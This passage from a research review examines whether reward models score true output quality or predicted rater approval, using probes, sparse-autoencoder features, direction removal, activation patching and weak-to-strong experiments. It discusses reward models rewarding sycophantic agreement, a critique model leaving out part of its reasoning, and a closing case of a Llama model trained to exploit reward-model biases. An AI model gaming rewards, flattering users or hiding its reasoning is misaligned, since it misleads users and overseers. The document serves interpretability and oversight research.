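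The source of the ratings matters more than either problem for telling quality from rater belief. A "correctness" head trained on people's ratings learns how correct an answer seems to them, much like MRMBench's correctness probe. The design would be more useful if a developer trained one head on verified answers and another on raters' verdicts about the same outputs, then compared how much weight each gets. Even then, the verified head would have been shown to track correctness only on outputs that somebody could check.

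Zhang and colleagues propose SARM, which puts a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model. They train the autoencoder on a Llama-3 model's middle layer, discard the later layers and attach a linear head to the feature strengths. With the 8B model this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. The score is exactly the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. There is no leftover w·e, because the head doesn't receive the part of the state that the features don't capture.

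This makes the arithmetic fully transparent, but the features still need labels. GPT-4o labeled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations". It activates on texts including a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a standard closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. If the feature represents courteous sign-offs, SARM is rewarding a surface cue that has been mislabeled as ethics. Another positively weighted feature, "calculations and programming", activates on worked answers to mathematical problems. We can't tell from the label whether it would activate less if the answers were wrong.

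Using readable features did not make SARM less accurate. The version built from the 8B model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model of the same family. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size and repeated the preference training, the model still scored 68.4. The meaningful features helped, but a reward model can reach most of that accuracy with features that never had a meaning.

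SARM learns from ordinary comparisons, so under the theorem of Lang and colleagues its weights should come to reflect what raters believe, given enough data. But it gives researchers a shorter list of things to check. They could take the features with the largest weights and test each one on outputs that raters are known to misjudge.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the state into two parts. The reward head receives only the "causal" part. A second head is trained to predict preferences from the "non-causal" part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. A decoder must be able to rebuild the state from both parts together, which keeps the encoder from discarding information.

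Yang and colleagues define the causal part as containing what is sufficient to predict human preference, which, despite the name, may not be what makes an answer good. If raters consistently prefer polished proofs, polish helps predict their choices, so the second head could use it unless training moved it into the causal part. The method can filter out properties that have no bearing on raters' choices, but it cannot identify properties that wrongly influence them.

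One CausalRM experiment gave a better result than this argument predicts. The experiment added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and only 20% of the rejected ones. When just one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. On test data where the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points compared with a model trained on clean data, while CausalRM's fell by only 1.7. Yet the phrase predicted preference very well in training, so by the definition it belonged in the causal part. The explanation may be another term in the training objective, which limits how much information the causal part can hold and might favour predictors that apply to every pair. CausalRM might respond quite differently to a subtle error that most raters miss than to a fixed phrase.

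### Written reasons

A generative reward model that writes a critique before its verdict seems the easiest kind to interpret. If it writes that the third line of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, the network has evidently detected the error, and researchers don't need a probe or dictionary to establish that.

The absence of such a remark is much harder to interpret, because a model that writes critiques could leave out part of its reasoning, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the forbidden macro case described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

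The wording of a critique is also poor evidence about which hypothesis is true. Raters explain their choices in terms of quality, even when a proof's notation has misled them. A model that has learned to predict raters' verdicts and imitate their explanations will therefore call a proof rigorous and clear, just as a model that had checked the proof would.

The design determines how much the critique can affect the score. In the two-headed hybrids that Wu lists, the score can't depend on the critique unless the critique is fed back into the network before scoring, and the two may rest on different features of the same state. When the verdict follows the critique in a single text, the critique can influence it. A researcher can test this by deleting a sentence, such as the one about the division by zero, and letting the model continue from the edited text. If the verdict stays the same, the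 model probably didn't rely on that sentence. If it changes, the sentence mattered, but the researcher still has to find out why the model wrote it.

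## What happens to the reward when internal states are changed

Probes and feature dictionaries don't change a reward model's computation, so establishing what a score depends on requires an intervention. Most published interventions on reward models concern either surface cues, such as length, or agreement with the user.

### Removing directions just before the head

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, altered the final states of five open reward models. Three are second-generation Skywork models, one built on Llama and two on Qwen. The fourth is a Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa. To find a direction for length, they averaged the final states of long answers, subtracted the average for short answers and rescaled the difference to a unit vector p. They then applied direction removal to each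 final state h, with a factor α for its strength:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

They set α = 1, for full removal, in nearly all their experiments. To remove several at once, they first made the directions perpendicular to one another.

Only the reward head comes after this state. If the head is linear, deleting a direction from the state has the same effect on the score as deleting it from the head's weights:

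w·h_new = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

So the experiment measures how much the head relies on p, but it can't undo the effects of earlier layers. If neat notation had already inflated the estimate of a proof's validity in an earlier layer, removing the neatness direction here would leave that estimate inflated.

The length experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a version of the correct answer that a language model had padded with extra explanation (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

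| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | After removal | Long correct answer, before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model appeared accurate when the correct answer was long, but removing the length direction reduced its accuracy to chance. The newer models gave long answers scores that were too low, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers' efforts to train out a preference for length. Removing the direction corrected most of this bias in three of the four. The change in Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant.

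A padded correct answer may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but if the standard is getting the sum right, padding shouldn't make it lose to a wrong answer more often. These results therefore count against pure quality scoring, although correctness clearly still affected the newer models' scores. They provide little evidence about whether the reward tracks predicted rater belief, because nobody collected raters' verdicts on the same answers.

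Hedging had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at ranking it above a direct wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 points. After they removed the hedging direction, each model's penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

They also compared direct and hedged versions of the same correct answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Skywork's Llama model preferred the direct version 99.7% of the time on questions it otherwise ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. After removal, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The final state evidently held an estimate of whether the answer was right, and a general penalty for hedging had hidden its effect on this comparison. The pattern was weaker elsewhere, and Skywork's larger Qwen model still preferred the direct version 60.8%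 of the time on the mathematics questions it got wrong. An estimate of whether raters would think the answer right could also produce this pattern, since raters aren't known to misjudge these questions.

Removing these directions barely reduced the models' general accuracy. The models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before the removal. After Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, hedging or the position of an answer in a list, separately or together, the average was between 69.3% and 70.1%. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

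The directions can also carry useful information, and what works as a surface cue in one reward model may partly reflect sound judgment in another. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it had ranked the answers correctly. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama model. Removing them at half strength (α = 0.5) left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

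### A slope that follows from the arithmetic

Nadaf added directions instead of removing them. He took six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and found a unit vector v for each by averaging the differences between contrasting examples. He then added αv to the internal state for values of α from −2 to 2 and measured the change in the score. On Skywork's first-generation Llama model, plotting this change against α gave an almost perfectly straight line for each concept. The table gives each direction's alignment with the head (the cosine of its angle with w) and the slope of its line.

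| Concept | Alignment | Slope | Slope divided by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column, which is not in Nadaf's results, is nearly constant. Simple algebra predicts this if he added the directions to the final state. The head's equation then gives

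change in score = w·(αv) = α × |w| × alignment

Adding any of the directions changes the reward linearly, with a slope equal to the direction's alignment multiplied by the length of w, though the rescaling step before the head could cause small deviations. The library changes the final layer by default, but Nadaf does not state which layer he used. If it was the final layer, the slopes only repeat the alignments and add no causal evidence. Adding the directions to a middle layer would be a real test, because the later layers could amplify, cancel or reverse the change.

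On ArmoRM, which has no single w, the same ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10.

The Skywork alignments are also odd because confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions raise the score by similar amounts. The six directions may share a component, for example if the positive example in each pair tended to be the better answer overall. Nadaf also tested Skywork directly and found that it gave lower scores to confident, long and sycophantic answers, although the directions for confidence, verbosity and agreement all raise the score. He suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That may be right, but the direct tests used only two or three pairs each, and a shared component would explain the conflict just as well.

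### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Of Fein and colleagues' experiments, the one on sycophancy bears most directly on whether reward models use what they represent. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models scored it above the correct answer in 24% (Skywork's larger Qwen model) to 63% (the DeBERTa model) of cases.

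Some of these errors may have nothing to do with agreeing with the user. On questions the DeBERTa model had answered correctly without help, it ranked the correct answer first only 60% of the time when the user suggested that answer. The extra sentence seems to have disrupted its scores in general. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of agreement, because it ranked the correct answer first 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it but followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time.

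Fein and colleagues then removed a direction for agreement, which they had found by comparing answers that matched the user's suggestion with answers that didn't. The table gives four of the results. The wrong-suggestion columns cover questions the model had answered correctly on its own, and the right-suggestion columns cover questions it had got wrong.

| Model and questions | Wrong suggestions followed, before | After removal | Right suggestions followed, before | After removal |
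|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI, mathematics | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, MMLU | 21.9% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |

In most cases, removal reduced harmful agreement but reduced useful agreement more. On mathematics, the AllenAI model got worse in both respects. This may be because the models' final states don't clearly separate the two kinds of agreement. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on those states to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly in the four newer models.

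These reward models had enough information to rank the correct answer first but failed to do so after a wrong suggestion. The final state might still represent the correct answer while the head gives more weight to agreement with the suggestion. Or the suggestion might change the earlier computation so that the final state no longer represents the correct answer clearly. The classifier's poor results favour the second explanation, although the final state could still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

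Following a wrong suggestion can also be consistent with estimating quality. Suppose a reward model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and another option 0.3, and treats users as right 60% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the user names the second option, the odds favouring that option over the correct one become (0.3 × 0.6) to (0.4 × 0.133), or about 3.4 to 1, so switching is a reasonable use of the evidence. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.03, it should have kept its first answer. Fein and colleagues selected questions by whether the correct option came first, so their sample includes both kinds of case. Repeating the test on questions where the correct option came first by a wide margin would separate them.

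The rater's belief can differ from the user's opinion. If the rater knows that the user is wrong, a reward model that predicts the rater well would score agreement lower. A rater who doesn't know might trust the user or like agreeable answers. High scores for agreeing with wrong suggestions are therefore compatible with predicting approval, with treating agreement as a surface cue and, as the probabilities show, with an uncertain estimate of quality. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required verdicts from raters who had seen the same suggestions.

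### Where a stated opinion enters the network

If truth and opinion have merged by the final state, they may be easier to separate earlier. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in three language models of seven to nine billion parameters. They chose multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion.

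A patch that restores the correct answer might act on the opinion or on the model's general mechanism for choosing an answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Chen and colleagues used three versions of each question. The first had no opinion, the second had a wrong opinion, and the third had no opinion but swapped the letters on two options, so the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason. They copied the last token's state from the first version into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original letter.

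In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the swapped version had almost no effect before layer 17, but patching the version with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

Patching individual attention heads gave similar results. A small group of early heads affected only the version with the opinion. Probes on their outputs decoded the user's wrong answer well and the correct answer poorly. Later heads affected both altered versions, and probes on them decoded whichever answer the model was about to give. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on the plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion signal involved more heads. Eight of the ten most important early heads in Llama were the same when the questions had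 no answer letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible.

A language model can carry a user's stated opinion separately from its own answer for several layers, and researchers can intervene before the two combine. The later heads seem to retrieve the user's answer instead of keeping the correct one alongside it, which matches the second explanation for the reward models' errors. Accuracy on plain questions is an incomplete check on the intervention because it can't show whether a model without its opinion heads would still benefit from a correct suggestion, a benefit the reward models lost.

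Two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied come from the Llama 3.1 8B family, so researchers could check whether the same heads carry the user's opinion there. They would have to account for the fact that a reward model computes its score at the end of the answer, whereas the language model predicts from the end of the prompt, so the opinion may take a longer route to the last token. Finding the same heads would explain only how the user's opinion affects the score. A circuit for the rater's belief would have to infer that belief, because the prompt usually doesn't state it.

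### Editing neurons in earlier layers

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, changed neuron activity inside the network, where later layers could respond to the changes. They looked for neurons whose activity at the last token correlated with one of five surface cues: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap with the prompt's wording. While the model scored an answer, they held these neurons at their median values from a sample of 500 comparisons. Two answers would then differ less in the information these neurons carried.

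The paper's opening example resembles the two proofs. One answer about autumn leaves is well formatted but invents a hormone, and the other is plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer about 0.016 higher. With the chosen neurons held fixed, it scored the correct answer about 0.063 higher. A single example with such small gaps proves little, but this is the change one would hope for if the model had an estimate of correctness that formatting was obscuring.

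The overall results were much weaker. The table shows each model's accuracy on the difficult part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, and how often each model preferred the longer answer when labelling a new set of comparisons.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard, before | After | Longer answer preferred, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | 45.7% | 47.6% | 54.9% | 51.7% |
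| FsfairX, 7B | 49.8% | 49.0% | 63.2% | 63.4% |

The method changed 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's, which may explain the difference. Language models trained on the relabelled comparisons often did better in head-to-head tests, even when FsfairX supplied the labels. The share of longer preferred answers hardly changed in FsfairX's labels, so it isn't clear that reduced length bias caused the improvement.

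Most of the neurons that correlated with the cues were in early layers, which makes sense because counting exclamation marks takes little computation. But a neuron that correlates with length may also respond to something that long answers tend to have, such as more complete working. Holding that neuron fixed would remove both signals. To find out which one mattered, a researcher would need some answers that differ in length but not in completeness, and others that differ in completeness but not in length.

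### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Even a successful edit may not bring a reward model closer to tracking quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with scores from Skywork's second-generation Llama reward model, adding a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

Lamparth and colleagues' penalty changes the reward from outside the network, as Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty did. Raising λ from 0 (no penalty) to 8 cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The training was repeated four times at each setting. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed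 at their pre-training levels, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

A likely reason is that hedging adds words. At λ = 8, deleting a ten-token hedge raises the adjusted reward by 0.8, on top of any reward the model already gives for sounding sure. The language model learned to give shorter answers partly by becoming overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of outputs can fail to detect the problem. In Theorem 3.9, they construct four situations with the same reward model, the same edit and the same test outputs. Only the language model at the start of training differs. Every possible score on the test outputs is the same in all four situations, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. Yet training on the edited reward has four different results:

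- True reward rises, and no other surface cue changes.
- True reward rises, but another cue shifts as well.
- Another cue shifts, and true reward does not rise.
- True reward falls, although no other cue changes.

To tell these apart, a developer has to train or select outputs with the edited reward, then measure both true reward and the other cues in the results. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported enough to establish success by this standard. When they used Fein and colleagues' method for removing length to choose the best of 64 answers, four of the five reward models improved, but the AllenAI model got worse.

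The theorem also limits what we can conclude from the stable RewardBench 2 scores. A reward model might predict raters' approval from polish, confidence and length. If a researcher removed the length direction, the reward would depend on the other two, and the model could keep its accuracy on a fixed benchmark without tracking quality any better.

### Attribution and patching disagree

Removing a direction requires a guess about what it represents. Attribution and activation patching can compare all the attention and MLP parts of a network without labels. Nadaf tested whether the two methods pick out the same parts. Using one pair of answers each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, he ranked the 64 parts by their contribution to the score gap between the answers, then by how much patching each one changed the score.

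| Pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If the methods agreed, the correlations would be close to 1, but some disagreement is natural. For example, an early layer might detect the division by zero in the polished proof without moving the state along w. Its attribution would then be zero, but patching that layer would still change the score if later layers used what it had detected.

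On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last MLP contributed 5.60 to the gap, more than any other part, yet patching it had almost no effect. Natural disagreement between the two measurements doesn't easily explain this. Nadaf attributes it to redundancy, meaning that other parts compensate for the one that changes. But only the rescaling step and the head come after the last MLP, so nothing is left to compensate. Replacing the MLP's output at the last token should change the score by roughly its contribution.

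The way the software lines up two answers may be the cause. It copies states position by position, up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original state, and in the last layer no other token affects the score. If the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives a state from partway through the other answer. In both cases, the patch fails to exchange the two states that the head would have read.

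The largest patching effect, a score change of 30.3 from patching the first MLP, also looks suspicious because the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in helpfulness was only 6.4. Unless this pair had an exceptionally wide gap, the patch changed the score by far more than swapping one answer for the other would. It probably gave the later layers a mixture of two unrelated texts.

Nadaf acknowledges that one pair per category makes the individual figures unreliable. The alignment problem would affect larger samples too, so more pairs alone wouldn't show how closely the two methods agree. His general warning against treating attribution as causal evidence still holds.

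### Unnatural states and unused pathways

A patched state may be one that the network would never produce by itself. Later layers learned to handle ordinary states, so their response to an unusual one may reveal little about how they normally work. Nadaf's library checks for this by measuring how far a patched state lies from the average of ordinary states, allowing for how much each direction usually varies, and flags any distance above 2. By the formula he gives, this threshold is too strict. If a state consisted of 4,096 numbers that varied independently, an ordinary state would typically be about 64 (the square root of 4,096) from the average, so the check would flag almost everything unless the software rescales the distance. Measuring the distances of ordinary states not used to calculate the average would give a better threshold.

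A patch can also mislead by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose two perpendicular directions in a middle layer have these properties:

- The value along n is 1 for valid proofs and −1 for invalid ones, but no later layer reads it.
- The value along d is 0 for every ordinary proof, but a later layer would raise the score if it changed.

Validity has no effect on this reward model's score. Patching n alone doesn't change the score, and neither does patching d alone, since both proofs have the same value along d. A researcher might instead patch the diagonal direction v = (n + d)/√2, where the valid proof's component is 1/√2 and the invalid proof's is −1/√2. Copying the valid proof's component into the invalid proof's run changes the invalid proof's values along n and d from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The value along d is now 1, which never happens on ordinary proofs,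 and the score rises. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the score depends on validity.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. It is most likely to arise when someone searches for the direction with the largest effect, because that search would favour v over n. The difference-of-means method is safer in this example because valid and invalid proofs have the same average along d. The method therefore finds n, and patching n shows no effect, which is the correct result.

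In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. The objection is reasonable, since a network may represent validity along a direction that later layers read only in part, and the unread part doesn't make the rest irrelevant. The reply also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. Patching is still useful on either view. A researcher can split a direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, then check whether the first part differs between valid and invalid proofs in ordinary runs. In the example, the first part doesn't differ, which shows that the patching result is false.

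### Changing correctness and persuasiveness separately

The experiments so far changed length, hedging or agreement without data on what raters would believe about the answers. A better test would make two kinds of change to the same reward model. It would vary a proof's correctness while raters find it equally convincing, then vary how convincing it is while its correctness stays the same. Fein and colleagues' length experiment is a partial precedent, because it varied length while the answer stayed correct. Nobody appears to have run both parts of this test using raters' verdicts.

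For the first half, a researcher could take a valid proof and change one symbol so that a divisor becomes zero. If both versions have the same number of tokens, their positions match one to one, which avoids the alignment problem in Nadaf's experiment. The researcher would keep only pairs in which raters accept both proofs equally often, say 70% of the time. Quality scoring gives the valid proof 1 and the invalid one 0, while the three mechanisms that reproduce raters' beliefs give both 0.7.

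The outputs alone would therefore be enough to identify quality scoring on these pairs. Patching the validity state then distinguishes corrected quality from approval prediction and cue counting, provided that neither of those uses the state. Under corrected quality, the score can rise as high as 1.7.

For the second half, she takes two versions of a proof with the same error. Raters accept one 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the versions differ only in polish, copying the states that carry it from the less accepted version into the other lowers the score under every mechanism except quality scoring, so the test can't distinguish approval prediction from cue counting. To separate them, she could keep the polish the same and vary how easy the error is to notice. One version might divide by x − x, and the other by a − b several lines after setting a equal to b.

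The table gives the predicted effect of each patch on an invalid proof that raters accept 70% of the time. The numbers are invented.

| State copied into the run | Quality scoring | Corrected quality | Approval prediction | Cue counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, from an equally convincing valid proof | Rises from 0 to 1 | Rises from 0.7 to as much as 1.7 | Stays at 0.7 | Stays at 0.7 |
| Polish, from a clumsy version | Stays at 0 | Falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | Falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | Falls from 0.7 to 0.2 |
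| Visibility of the error, from a version where it is obvious | Stays at 0 | Falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | Falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | Stays at 0.7 |

If the patch doesn't change the score, the result is harder to interpret than if it does, because the patch might be incomplete or the correction might have adjusted. The researcher could try several layers, patch in both directions and hold the suspected correction fixed with a second patch. She should also copy states between two valid proofs that raters find equally convincing. If that changes the score as much as copying validity does, the patch is probably disturbing the network generally.

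Matching proofs for persuasiveness requires many ratings. If ten people judge a proof that 70% of raters would accept, the standard error of the measured acceptance rate is about 14 percentage points, so a single pair can look matched by luck. Over 200 pairs, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 1.4 points. But if the researcher uses the same ratings to choose the pairs, some will match only because of chance errors in those ratings. A second group of raters should therefore judge the chosen pairs before she measures any scores.

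## Tests on models whose answer is known in advance

Nobody knows whether an ordinary reward model's score tracks output quality or predicted rater belief, so nobody can check the result of a probe or a patching experiment on it. Researchers can get around this by training a model so that they know what it tracks, then testing whether an internal method finds it. If the method fails, its results on ordinary reward models deserve little trust. A success is stronger evidence for the method the more closely what the model was trained to track resembles what ordinary training would produce.

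### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training label was the correct answer if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a rule that was often wrong if it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

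The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions, where the model's answer is also the correct one, and tested them on Bob's hard questions. A probe would make Bob's mistakes if it had learned to predict the model's answer rather than detect the truth.

They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's answers reached 0.53 when judged against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best of the probes trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so it recovered most of the difference:

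(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, calculated from unrounded figures. Excluding two datasets where the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, the share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on questions about sentiment and about which hemisphere a city is in.

These figures cover all of Bob's hard questions, including those where his rule happens to give the correct answer. In a stricter test, the researchers kept only questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means a probe always matches the truth and 0 means it always matches Bob. Probes trained on Alice's answers still matched the truth when the prompt named Bob. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output when the prompt named Alice.

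Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, including its mistakes. The final layer still contained the truth, however. A probe trained there on correct labels from Bob's own prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's.

The models that had learned Bob's rule are therefore a real case of the gap described earlier between representing the truth and using it.

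Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's mistakes without any examples of them. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question were from the usual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method worked almost perfectly on most datasets where the model's behaviour differed clearly between the two names, and less well on the others, so the detector seems to respond to more than the name itself.

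A reward model has no equivalent of the name. If it predicts rater belief, it probably does so on every input, and the prediction differs from quality only where raters are wrong. Its internal states on those inputs may then look normal. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover a model that always uses the same mechanism and departs from the truth only where people can't check.

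### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human rater with a small language model whose mistakes they could look up. This supervisor had learned from correct labels but was not very capable. A much larger model, the student, then learned only from the supervisor's labels. It could copy the supervisor's mistakes or use its own knowledge to do better. Burns and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

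(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 62%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language tasks. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues don't explain why reward modelling differs from the language tasks.

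The 10% figure suggests that reward models are especially likely to copy whoever labels their data, but the experiment only tests whether they avoid the errors of a small network. It can't show whether they avoid the errors of human raters, because the "correct" labels in this dataset were the answers those raters had picked. A student that recovered the whole gap would have predicted the raters' choices better, including their mistaken ones.

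The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. On the reward modelling data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. It seems to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

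Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than their labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, students learned the mistakes much faster than those of a real supervisor. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into the prompt so that students could copy it directly, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. These results support the earlier argument that random errors mostly average out and that errors tied to a simple surface cue do the most damage.

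On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers trained a linear probe on correct labels, and it reached 72% accuracy on the final states of the original model. After they fine-tuned the model on the supervisor's flawed labels, a new probe reached 78%, so correctness had become easier to decode. The reward models in MRMBench also mostly beat their baselines on correctness probes, but this result shows that such a gain can occur in a model trained on flawed labels.

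Later work has mostly confirmed that students can learn too much from their supervisors. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive bounds on the student's error and conclude that excessive optimisation makes the student rely too heavily on the weak labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that removing wrong labels by simple filtering can leave a poorer set of questions, so that students do badly on hard ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains from weak-to-strong training to the fact that a student and a supervisor with different knowledge can together produce a model more accurate than either. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses mathematically how a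 large two-layer network learns to estimate a reward from a small, specialised network.

A student's gains on familiar data can also be misleading. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) trained student reward models of eight billion parameters on labels from supervisors of one to two billion, then tested them on preference datasets that neither had seen. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.52 on another. A student trained on a different dataset did worse than its supervisor on new data, although on familiar data it had recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A percentage that large is possible only when the supervisor is already almost as accurate as the ceiling, so it is a poor measure of how much the student learned.

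Le and colleagues suspected that the weak labels were pulling the student's internal states away from useful representations, so they added a penalty for moving those states too far from the original language model's. In one case, the penalty raised the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 points to 4.41. The method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't establish which properties the penalty preserved. Their test datasets also record preferences, so a student that transfers well may have learned what annotators in general like.

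### A feature for exploiting reward models

Sparse autoencoders have had a smaller test of this kind. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to exploit biases in reward models. The model first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 such biases. Further training favoured answers that exploited most of them, for instance by recommending films, adding needless decimal places or giving a country's population in brackets. The model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of this second stage, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours that stage favoured.

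The researchers then examined the model with a dictionary made for the original Llama. They ranked the features by total activity over many prompts and looked at the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or adding decimals, and also on the documents describing the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model connects its behaviour with what it learned about reward models.

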